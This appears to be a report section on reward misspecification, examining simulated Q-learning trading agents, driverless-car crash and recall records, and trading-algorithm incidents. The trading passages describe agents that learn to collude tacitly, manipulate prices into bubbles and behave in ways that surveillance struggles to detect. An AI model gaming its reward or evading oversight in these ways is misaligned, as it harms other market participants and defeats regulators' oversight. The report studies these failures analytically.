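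In every period the agent goes through the same steps:

1. It finds the row for the current situation.
2. It usually places the order with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries a random one. Random orders are common at the start and become steadily rarer.
3. The market sets a price, and the agent receives its profit π.
4. The next situation appears, and the agent updates the one cell it used.

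The update is

$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\pi + \rho\,Q_{\text{next}})$$

where Q_next is the highest estimate in the new row. The weight on new experience, α, was 0.01, and the discount factor on future profit, ρ, was 0.95.

Suppose an agent's estimate is 230 both for holding back and for buying more. If it buys more, it earns 14, but the resulting high price leaves it in a situation where its best estimate is 220, so its estimate for buying more falls to 229.93. If it holds back, it earns 12.5 and reaches a situation where its best estimate is 230, so its estimate for holding back rises to 230.01. Over millions of periods, such small changes can make holding back look better, even though it earns less at first.

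### Restraint with a price trigger

The next situation is worth less after a high price because the other agent also uses the last price to choose its order. Early in training, when both agents trade largely at random, large orders earn more than small ones, so both agents learn to favour them. As random trading fades, both agents place large orders at the same time more often, and their estimates for large orders gradually fall. Eventually, small orders have higher estimates in situations where the last price moved only moderately. When both agents place small orders, the next price also moves only moderately, so the agents stay in those situations.

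After a large price movement, both agents go back to large orders for a while. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, and the return to large orders a punishment. The agents have only learned that large orders are the most profitable choice after a large price movement, and have no concept of punishing anyone.

To check this explanation, Dou and colleagues added unexpected orders to markets in which the agents had finished learning. An extra order of about 0.25% of a speculator's average order had no effect on the next period's trading. Extra orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% made the agents trade more aggressively, by similar amounts. The reaction was much weaker one period later. The researchers also forced one agent to place a larger order for a single period. That agent gained at the other's expense, but in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual.

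In another test, the researchers hid the last price from the agents, and the extra profit fell to zero. This is good evidence that the agents' restraint depended on seeing the price.

### Restraint through biased learning

In a noisy market, an agent can tell little from the last price about what the other agent did, so price triggers stop working. The agents still earned more than competing agents would, about 54 units each when the noise was high. Dou and colleagues call this result "artificial stupidity" and the price-trigger result "artificial intelligence".

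The cause is that the agents correct overestimates of an order's value more readily than underestimates. A random $1 price movement against a trader costs $25 on 25 shares and $33 on 33 shares, so large orders produce the worst losses. After such a loss, the agent sharply lowers its estimate for the large order and rarely tries it again, which leaves the estimate too low. After a lucky gain, the estimate is too high, but the agent keeps placing the order and later results correct the estimate. The agents therefore tend to stop placing large orders, even when those orders would pay well on average.

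When the researchers forced one agent to trade more aggressively in this market, it earned more and the other agent did not react. The first agent then went back to its usual small orders. Each agent could have earned more by trading more aggressively on its own, but because both held back, both earned more than they would have in competition.

Biased learning also prevailed at every noise level when few investors ignored the news. Adding speculators, up to a total of nine, generally reduced the extra profits in both kinds of market. But Dou and colleagues warn that a regulator who tried to prevent price triggers by limiting the agents' memory might make the bias worse. In both cases, prices also reflected the assets' true values less accurately.

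The paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared as a working paper in July 2025, but the *American Economic Review* had already asked Dou and colleagues to revise and resubmit it.

### Agents that plan ahead

The agents in these experiments traded a new asset every period, so they could not buy something cheaply, drive up its price and sell it later. A second project by the same three researchers made this possible. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes agents with a planning module that estimates how today's trades will affect later opportunities. The market also includes investors who buy when prices have been rising, and professional traders with limited means to correct wrong prices.

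The agents learned to create bubbles. After good news, they bought heavily at the same time, which pushed the price above the asset's true value and attracted the trend-following investors, and then they sold. They could also do the reverse, pushing the price too low before buying back. This happened when trend-following was strong, and again the agents did not communicate.

Coordinating a bubble is harder than holding back. Once the price is far too high, each agent has a reason to abandon the plan. If no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish an agent that failed to do its part. According to Dou, the agents overcame both problems with a more complicated set of price triggers.

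In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein considers this more worrying for regulators than the earlier result, because the bubbles make prices more volatile as well as less informative. It is also much closer to what people usually mean by market manipulation.

### Whether profit is a wrong reward

One could argue that these agents' rewards were not misspecified, because a trading firm wants profit and the agents made more of it. Other investors lost money. On this view, the problem is the same as with a factory that benefits its owners but harms other people by polluting a river.

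The argument is weaker for spoofing. *What criminal and civil law tell us about safe RL* (Ashton, 2021) notes that manipulation can be profitable and that algorithms are subject to the same laws as other participants on an exchange. Most firms presumably want their profit to come from legal trading, even if nobody writes down the requirement that it be legal. For those firms, a reward that counts only profit omits something they care about, as does a driving reward with no penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

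Simulated profit is an imperfect measure even for a firm that doesn't care about the law. Fines, legal fees and business lost after a scandal would reduce the firm's real profit, but an agent trained without these costs isn't penalised for manipulation. This is why the fine in Martínez-Miranda and colleagues' experiment changed the best strategy.

The law is hard to express as a numerical penalty, however. Ashton explains that trading with the intention of changing a price is an offence, and that most attempts at manipulation fail. A trader may legally buy a share because they expect it to rise, but not because they expect their own purchase to raise it. The same order can therefore be legal or illegal depending on the reason for it. A table of 46,500 estimates contains no reasons, so a designer cannot simply add a penalty for bad intentions.

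Collusion is an even harder case. Dou and colleagues say that existing competition enforcement looks for communication or shared intent, and their agents had neither. A firm that wanted to maximise legal profit might be satisfied with such agents. Their collusion would then fail the fourth condition for specification gaming, that the designers did not want the behaviour.

*Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. The objection to the wording is fair, but it doesn't affect the finding that the agents competed less, at other investors' expense. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results, and they acknowledge that an influential earlier study of pricing algorithms might not have counted the biased-learning version as collusion.

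Spoofing and benchmark manipulation are therefore best described as reward misspecification if the firm wants to obey the law. Price-triggered restraint looks more like a conflict between the firm and everyone else. The biased agents have a different problem, because each failed to find the most profitable order available to it. Wong and Campajola's simulated broker similarly traded inaccurately despite having a correct reward, but the biased agents' mistakes happened to make them money.

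### Whether the results apply to real markets

Experiments with people often raise doubts about external validity, or whether the results would hold outside the laboratory. Goldstein argues that such concerns are "unlikely to arise" with AI agents, because the agents do not know whether they are in a laboratory or a real market. He calls the results "quite credible" as a guide to real markets. In the slides for the talk, Goldstein (2026) more cautiously describes the experiments as "less subject to external validity concerns" than experiments on people.

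The argument deals with one real problem, since a Q-learning agent will not behave better when a researcher is watching, as a person might. But the simulated market also has to resemble a real one. Goldstein's own work with Dou and Ji shows how much this matters. The agents' restraint worked differently when noise increased, and in the low-noise market it disappeared when they could not see the last price.

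The quiet market also had extremely little noise trading. With the published settings, a speculator's typical order works out to about 100 units, while the noise trader's random orders had a standard deviation of 0.1. Price triggers were the main mechanism only while that standard deviation stayed below about 3. Most real markets probably have far more trading unrelated to news, which makes the biased-learning result more relevant to them.

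Training took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period per second during normal American trading hours, that would take between three and a half and roughly 8,500 years. Faster trading would shorten this, but in the experiment the asset's true value becomes known at the end of every period, which rarely happens that quickly in real markets. Each agent also tried every order size more than a million times through random exploration alone, and in a real market those orders would cost money. Dou and colleagues write that costly exploration, slow learning and limited data make training in live markets impractical.

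They answer that firms first train agents in simulated markets, as hedge funds often do with order-execution programs. This removes most of the cost, but it also means that rival firms would normally train their agents separately. In the experiment, the two agents learned together until neither had changed its strategy for a million periods. An agent trained only against its own firm's simulation of a competitor might not respond to the real competitor's prices in the way that keeps both restrained. Biased learning might survive separate training better because it does not depend on the agents reacting to each other.

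Real markets also contain many kinds of trader. Dou and colleagues tried agents with different learning speeds and a market maker that used Q-learning, and the agents still made extra profits, but all the speculators were Q-learners. *Ex Machina* compares Q-learning agents with language models in a simulated investment fund, where investors have to decide whether to withdraw their money before others do. The Q-learning agents often withdrew too early. The language models behaved more as economic theory predicts, but their differing beliefs made them less coordinated. The choice of algorithm can therefore change the result even in the same simulated setting.

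However, real trading programs may be more alike than this comparison suggests. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) describes a concern that many traders will adopt similar strategies and make markets more fragile. If several large firms used similar software, the experiments with identical agents would be more realistic.

The markets that Dou and colleagues simulated also have no regulator, and no compliance department that might switch an agent off. Surveillance would probably catch a crude spoofer sooner than two agents that trade slightly less than they could. Goldstein told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that the agents come to behave in a way that is hard to detect.

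Dou and colleagues describe their study as a "proof of concept" and call for later work with realistic, data-based markets. Their claim is more modest than Goldstein's, and the evidence supports it better. Comparing the simulations with real trading would help settle the matter, but Goldstein says researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms.

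## Accident reports, recalls and investigations of driverless cars and robots

Driverless cars have a much fuller public record than trading programs or other robots. In the United States, companies must report crashes and safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, and California collects its own reports. A separate federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates a few cases in depth.

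None of the standard forms has a field for the objective the software was optimising. Of the best-known incidents, the Waymo taxis' driving past stopped school buses comes closest to a documented reward misspecification, but Waymo has made only part of the objective public.

### What companies have to report

NHTSA gets most of its crash data through the Standing General Order, a legal demand that it sent to 108 companies in June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and driver assistance systems that control both steering and speed while a person stays responsible.

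NHTSA's current crash-reporting order is the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A company must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. The deadline is five days if someone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an airbag went off. For automated driving systems, it is also five days if a vehicle needed towing. Less serious crashes involving these systems go into monthly reports if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if the car was the only vehicle involved, or if the car itself struck something.

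The original order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. A 2023 amendment introduced a five-day deadline for less serious ones, as Walters and Watkins (2023) explained in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*. The 2025 amendment extended the deadline for the most serious crashes to five days too. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes, duplicate reports and several fields. Roach (2026), in *Supporting Statements Part A*, NHTSA's application to continue the reporting, estimates that reporting now takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. Without reports of those minor crashes, researchers could miss a slightly wrong reward, because it might show up only as a pattern of small scrapes.

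According to the National Archives' *Request for Disposition Authority* (2024), each report covers the vehicle, the scene, the crash and its aftermath, and ends with a narrative in the company's own words. Companies can claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA publishes the rest because police forces and public crash databases already provide the same kind of information. Police officers don't know a car's reward function, so it is safe to conclude that none of those other fields covers it. A company could describe the reward function in its narrative, but is not required to.

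Even basic fields in the accident reports can be wrong. Some companies reported driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct the data.

The table compares the main kinds of record.

| Record | Who prepares it | What triggers it | Main contents | Is there a field for the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order report | Manufacturer or operator | A crash that meets the thresholds | Vehicle, scene, movement, damage, injuries, narrative | No |
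| Recall report | Manufacturer | A safety defect | Defect, risk, cause, chronology, remedy | No |
| California collision report | Company testing on public roads | A collision that causes damage, injury or death | Vehicles, injuries, conditions, description | No |
| California disengagement report | Company testing on public roads | A failure of the system, or a driver taking over for safety | Date, place, who took over, reason | No |
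| Answers to a NHTSA information request | Company under investigation | A possible defect | Whatever NHTSA asks for | No fixed form |
| NTSB report | NTSB investigators | An event that the agency chooses to investigate | Sequence of events, probable cause, recommendations | No fixed form |

California requires collision reports within ten days. Its yearly disengagement reports list each takeover, often with only a brief phrase about a perception or planning problem as the reason. A planning problem could equally be a badly weighted objective or a software bug. California introduced both reports to monitor testing, so they are a poor guide to finished products.

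### Tesla's missing narratives

For most of a year, Tesla withheld the narrative of every robotaxi crash it reported. Fortune (2026) explained in February that the company could disclose a crash but claim the details as confidential business information. NHTSA tells companies to bracket only the specific words they want to protect and to support each claim with a separate request, which the agency may refuse, but Tesla's public reports had a notice in place of the entire narrative.

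Tesla was the only operator of an automated driving system to withhold its crash narratives as confidential, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Waymo, Zoox and others had published detailed accounts. Tesla argued that competitors could use the narratives to judge its progress. By May 2026 it had refiled the old reports with the narratives visible. It was still publishing narratives in July, when Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) quoted from one of four new reports. NHTSA's rule has not changed, so any company may still claim that a narrative is confidential. The 17 narratives cover only robotaxis, not the driver assistance in customers' cars.

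The new information does help assign blame. In seven of the 17 crashes, another road user ran into a Tesla that was stopped or creeping forward. In one other crash a dog ran into the road, and in another a car reversed out of a parking aisle. In the remaining eight, a Tesla touched a fixed or parked object, such as a pole, a curb or a tow truck. Remote human operators were driving in two of those eight, so the software's objective can't explain them. In the Houston case, a remote operator was helping a car out of a dead end when it hit a tree stump.

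None of the narratives explains why the software acted as it did. In January 2026, for example, a Tesla came to a blocked alley, reversed and hit a wooden pole at 1 mph. The cameras may have missed the pole, the software may have misjudged the distance, or the penalty for passing close to objects may have been too small. Tesla could have written the same narrative in all three cases.

In another crash, an SUV rear-ended a Tesla that was creeping forward at 2 mph while giving way to traffic. Electrek wondered whether excessive caution contributes to such collisions. If it does, the software might put too much weight on avoiding risks ahead and too little on avoiding surprising the driver behind. But a sensible driver might also have crept forward there, and one crash isn't enough to tell whether the software was too cautious.

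### What Cruise left out

Publishing every narrative would not help much if companies left out the important facts. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty. Under the current order, the maximum for a related series of violations is about $139 million. Under a deferred prosecution agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise also admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits when its utilities regulator, which licenses robotaxi services, settled with the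 company for $112,500.

The incomplete account omitted that Cruise's software moved the car again after the collision, which was the only part of the incident that revealed much about the software. The rest described a driverless car hitting someone who had suddenly landed in front of it, which might have happened to any driver.

Cruise explained that decision when it recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which the car was supposed to get out of traffic. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor crash, so the immediate fault was misidentifying the collision. Arguably the objective was wrong too, because a car should stay still if its software can't determine whether a person is underneath. Cruise's explanation doesn't cover whether or how the software accounted for that risk.

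### Waymo's cars and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In September 2025, Waymo's taxis began driving on too soon after stopping or slowing down for such buses. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The cars had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. It had not caused this behaviour until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. In November, Waymo updated the software so that the cars no longer prioritised getting out of the way over waiting for the bus.

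A hypothetical example shows how a wrong priority could have stayed hidden until the August release. Suppose the software assigns a penalty of 10 points for blocking a priority vehicle and 4 points for passing a stopped school bus. With the old prediction method, the software estimates a 10% chance that the car is blocking the bus. Waiting has an expected penalty of 1 point, so the car waits. With the new method, the estimate rises to 60%. The expected penalty for waiting is now 6 points, so the car passes the bus.

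In this example the penalties were wrong all along, and the quality of the predictions determined whether anyone noticed. If the penalty for passing the bus had been 100 points, the car would not have gone, even with a wrong prediction about blocking it.

Nobody outside Waymo knows whether its software works this way. Waymo trains its driver partly with rewards, but the feature might be a fixed rule that involves no score. Still, Waymo could have corrected only the prediction method, but it describes the remedy in terms of priorities, which is good evidence that the prediction error was not the whole problem. The box labelled "Description of the cause" is blank on the recall form, and also in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), for a Waymo recall over freeway construction zones.

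The crash-reporting system did not expose the fault because Waymo's cars hit nobody in these incidents, so the Standing General Order did not require a report. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on. NHTSA opened its investigation on October 17 because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on its buses and gave the recordings to the police. Without those cameras, outsiders would probably have learned of far fewer violations.

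*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin district had documented 23 violations by late January 2026, and that violations continued after the recall. Later in 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy had worked. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

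At least one of the later violations had a different cause, a mistake by a human remote assistant. On January 12, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked the assistant, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to preliminary NTSB findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Despite the assistant's answer, a more cautious car might have stayed put while its cameras showed flashing lights.

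Waymo's explanation in the recall therefore probably covers only some of the violations. NHTSA's query is meant to find the causes of the later violations, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause, according to a September 2026 copy of its case page.

### A braking delay and a rolling stop

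People sometimes cite two older cases as examples of bad objectives, but in both the designers had chosen the behaviour.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 final report, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted her path badly. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

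Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking because they worried about false alarms. At about 43 mph, a car covers some 19 metres in that time. By the end of the delay, braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the software was designed to respond to such situations by sounding an alert and slowing the car gradually. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver looking at her phone instead of the road, and also criticised Uber's safety management.

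The delay was a fixed rule, not something an optimiser had discovered. It traded needless braking against late braking, and that trade-off was terrible for a car with an inattentive driver. The car was also in a test programme, so it was not a deployed system.

In early 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 customers' cars because a test version of its Full Self-Driving software let them roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla had added this feature deliberately. It worked only if the car detected no moving traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and the speed limits were low. NHTSA objected that rolling through stops broke the law and could increase the risk of a crash, and Tesla switched the feature off.

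A learned driving system might roll through stop signs because it was rewarded for short journeys or trained to imitate people. Someone watching from the pavement could not distinguish this from a programmed feature. Tesla's rolling stops are easy to classify only because the company described the feature in its recall report.

### The cases against the four conditions

Waymo's 2026 recall over flooded roads is another candidate. According to NHTSA, the software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. The slowing suggests that the software had detected a hazard, so the fault could be that it gave too little priority to avoiding it. But the software may instead have underestimated the water's depth. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted where the cars could go in bad weather and updated their maps. Neither change shows why the cars kept going.

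| Case | Was a system optimising? | Is the objective known? | Did the behaviour score at least as well? | Was it unwanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Not in choosing the delay | Only the braking rules | No evidence | No, Uber chose the delay |
| Tesla rolling stops, 2022 | Unclear | Only the conditions for the feature | Unknown | No, Tesla designed it |
| Cruise dragging, 2023 | Unclear | No | Unknown | Yes |
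| Waymo school buses, 2025 | Probably | Two competing aims, without weights | Plausible | Yes |
| Waymo after the remote assistant's answer, 2026 | Probably | No | Unknown | Yes |
| Waymo flooded roads, 2026 | Probably | No | Unknown | Yes |

None of these cases can be called specification gaming on the public evidence. Uber and Tesla wanted the behaviour in their cases, at least until it caused trouble. The other cases are ruled out mainly because the objective is unknown.

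The 2025 school-bus case is still useful evidence of misspecification. Waymo had apparently ranked two legitimate aims in the wrong order for a situation that its earlier software rarely identified. This closely matches Pan and colleagues' first type of misspecified reward, which has the right goals but the wrong weights. It is unclear whether those priorities were part of an objective that the software optimised or part of a rule that somebody wrote.

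### What an investigation can establish

A crash form for Uber's collision would have contained the speed, the place, the injury and perhaps a paragraph of description. Investigators learned of the one-second delay by obtaining the car's data and Uber's account of its software. NTSB investigators also learned what query the Waymo car had sent to its remote assistant in the Austin incident, for which no crash form existed.

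The NTSB has no enforcement power, but companies usually adopt its recommendations, as Lung and Carlson (2026) noted in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*. NHTSA can demand documents and fine a company that doesn't answer. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated December 3, 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for far more than a crash form covers. For each incident, it wanted video matched to the car's planned paths and its predictions of others' movements. It also asked for a brief explanation of the car's "decision-making", the failure mechanism, and every relevant change to the design since March 2020.

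These answers could separate some of the possible causes. If the records showed that the software predicted the bus would pull away, the prediction was wrong. If it predicted that the bus would stay and the car drove on anyway, the software's priorities would be the more likely cause. To go further, investigators would need the scores that the software gave to waiting and to driving on, the comparison that Knox and colleagues recommend. NHTSA asked for the metrics that Waymo uses to assess safety, which may differ from those it trains on, but did not directly ask for the scores.

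Investigators can also ask what the designers intended. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison covers only braking, so it doesn't show whether 17 mph was a sensible speed outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA said it expected to examine the system's "intended behavior" in such places. If Waymo wanted its cars to slow down near schools and they didn't, it would be worth checking how much weight the system gave to making progress. If Waymo never wanted that, anyone who thought the car was going too fast would be disagreeing with Waymo's judgement.

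The public may not see what companies tell regulators. In the summer of 2025, Tesla answered NHTSA's questions about its robotaxis in meetings, and no public version was available, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025). In March 2026, Tesla asked for material it had submitted about eight reported incidents to be kept confidential (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026). A regulator could therefore have evidence that a reward was misspecified while the public has only the crash form.

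### Factories and operating theatres

The records for other robots are less detailed. American employers must report a death at work to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. They must give the place, the time and a short description of what happened. An employer can write that a robot arm struck a worker without naming the robot's model or software.

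Many factory arms would not meet the first condition, because they repeat a path that an engineer programmed. When such an arm crushes someone who has stepped inside its fence, investigators usually ask why the power was on and whether the gate had a working switch. An accident involving a newer arm that had learned its movements from a reward could be described in the same few words, so the two kinds of accident would be hard to tell apart in the data.

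Makers of surgical robots must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually within 30 days. The FDA publishes these reports, which can include the manufacturer's own findings about the device. A study listed in the AI Incident Database covered 10,624 reports from 14 years, including 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. Common malfunctions included electrical sparks and broken pieces of instruments falling into patients.

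Even a large number of accident reports can't provide evidence of reward misspecification if the machines don't optimise anything. The surgical robots in that study mostly copied the movements of a surgeon's hands at a console and had no reward. A robot that had learned to stitch by itself could pull too tightly because its reward counted only closed wounds. However, a report of torn tissue would not include this cause unless the manufacturer investigated the reward and chose to describe it.

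## Market data, enforcement cases and lawsuits over trading algorithms

The public sees a trading algorithm's mistakes only as anonymous prices and order sizes, whereas pedestrians, passengers and school-bus cameras can observe a driverless car behaving oddly. Goldstein says researchers have no data on which market participants rely on which algorithms, and gives this as a reason for studying trading agents in simulated markets.

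Exchanges, brokers and regulators know more than the public, but they rarely know an algorithm's objective. In the best-known cases, details of the software became public only after a disaster or a dispute, when someone with legal powers asked for them.

### Who can see what

An exchange sees much more about trading than its customers do. CME Group, for example, owns the exchange that lists the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. It counted more than 250 firms, 8,300 accounts and 9,000 user IDs trading the contract during one hour of May 6, 2010. The public price feed that afternoon showed none of these identities.

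| Observer | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Prices, and the sizes of trades and waiting orders | Who placed an order, or whether a program did |
| Exchange | The firm, account and user ID behind each order | What the trader holds or trades elsewhere |
| Broker | The client's orders, and which of the broker's algorithms the client chose | The client's own software and reasons |
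| Regulator | Orders and trades from many accounts | The objective, unless it asks |
| Trading firm | Its own code and reward functions | The inside of software it buys from a supplier |

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, received trade data from exchanges and reporting firms at the end of each day, according to a speaker at a 2010 CFTC meeting. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) had access to account-level records of this kind, and their slides on *The Flash Crash* explain how they sorted 15,422 traders into categories. They had to classify accounts by behaviour, so an account that traded a great deal while holding very little at any moment counted as a high-frequency trader. Two accounts with the same label could have been running software with quite different objectives.

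European regulators can get closer to answering Goldstein's question. Since 2018, investment firms have had to include in their transaction reports a code for any algorithm that made the investment decision or carried out the order. A supervisor can use the code to gather one algorithm's trades, but the code is only a label chosen by the firm and doesn't show whether the algorithm learned from a reward. Outside researchers can't normally get the reports.

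### Confidential reports and annual reviews

Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, exchanges and brokers must report orders and trades they reasonably suspect are manipulative, including cancelled orders, to their national regulator. These suspicious transaction and order reports are confidential, and the sender must not tip off the trader. The sender describes the orders and gives reasons for the suspicion. A broker can do this without knowing anything about the trader's reward function, and usually knows nothing about it.

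EU standards known as RTS 6 also require firms that trade by algorithm to assess their algorithms, strategies and controls every year. The firm's risk staff write a validation report, internal auditors check it and senior managers approve it. Before using a new algorithm, the firm must test that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways. Regulators can ask for a description of a firm's strategies and the limits on them. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU.

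If a learned trading policy has ever gamed its reward in testing, the firm's internal files are a likely place to find evidence of it. But only the firm and its regulator have a right to read those files, and their quality varies. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed algorithmic trading controls in August 2025 and found improvements since its 2018 review, but it also found that some firms' self-assessments needed more detail and that some compliance staff lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the people who built the algorithms. Such staff are unlikely to notice a badly weighted term in a reward function.

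American rules focus on checking orders before they reach the market. A 2010 rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, requires brokers with market access to have controls that stop erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that the broker must keep a written description of the controls and review them regularly, and that its chief executive must certify them. An order blocked by these controls never reaches the exchange, so any record of the strange decision behind it stays with the broker or its client.

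### The sell program of May 6, 2010

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, and CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) put the temporary loss in market value at $1 trillion. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from pre-crash prices.

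The official account, the CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, presents the conclusions of the agencies' staff, on which the commissions themselves expressed no view. According to the summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), a mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall in prices. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

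If 100,000 contracts had changed hands in the previous minute, for example, the algorithm would try to sell 9,000 in the next. This is normally a sensible way to avoid swamping a market, because heavy trading usually means many people are willing to buy. On May 6 it no longer did. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

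In the 14 seconds just before the low point, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. At nine percent of volume, this trading signaled the algorithm to sell about 2,400 contracts, roughly 12 times as many as these firms had absorbed.

The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. The algorithm kept selling until about 2:51. It completed the order in 20 minutes. The same company had previously taken more than five hours to complete an order of that size, using a mix of manual trading and algorithms that also used price and time as inputs.

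### The dispute over its role

The official report did not name the seller, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. The company denied that its trading had been disruptive. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, it said it was one of 250 firms trading the contract during the sell-off and that the price had risen during its trade.

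The official timeline shows how this could be true. Of the 75,000 contracts, the algorithm sold about 35,000 while prices were falling, which leaves about 40,000, more than half the order, for the recovery in the six minutes or so after the low. This doesn't rule out that the earlier sales, made before and during the fall, contributed to it.

The order was under 5% of the roughly 1.6 million E-Mini contracts traded in the hour, but most of that volume came from firms that bought and resold within moments. In the 13 minutes up to the low, investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts, and investors adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The algorithm's 35,000 sales were larger than the gap of 30,000. This comparison is a better guide to the pressure on prices than the share of total volume, though it doesn't prove that the market would have stayed calm without the order. Prices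 were already falling because of the European debt crisis, and the number of waiting orders to buy had dropped by more than half since the morning.

CME Group considered trading largely orderly, noting that the gap between the best buying and selling prices had stayed at its minimum for most of the hour. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry were not convinced by the official explanation. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. In a later version of the paper, they stress that these traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. The traders' programs apparently behaved as they did on ordinary days, but in conditions that made this behaviour harmful.

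In 2015 the American authorities accused another trader, Navinder Sarao, who worked from a house near London. They alleged that he had used a program to spoof the market with large sell orders, and that this had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, but his plea did not establish how much his orders moved prices that afternoon. The official report had not mentioned him, and the public first learned of his possible role almost five years after the crash.

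The sell algorithm is the closest that the public record of trading comes to a case of a wrong objective causing harm. Its target used trading volume as a proxy for the market's ability to absorb sales. The proxy failed in unusual conditions, as Laidlaw and colleagues' account of misspecified rewards would predict. According to CFTC testimony, such programs usually aim for the best average price for a large order, and selling billions of dollars' worth of futures into a collapsing market was a poor way to get it.

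This case still doesn't qualify as specification gaming. The program is publicly described as following a fixed rule, with no sign that it searched for ways to score well, so the first condition isn't met. Whether the fourth is met is uncertain. Customers could choose an execution algorithm from a drop-down menu, and someone had picked one that ignored price. That person presumably did not want a crash, but may have been willing to accept a worse price to finish the order quickly.

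### Knight Capital's eighth server

On August 1, 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through orders it had not meant to send. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, technicians had installed new code on the router's servers but missed one of the eight, which still contained Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

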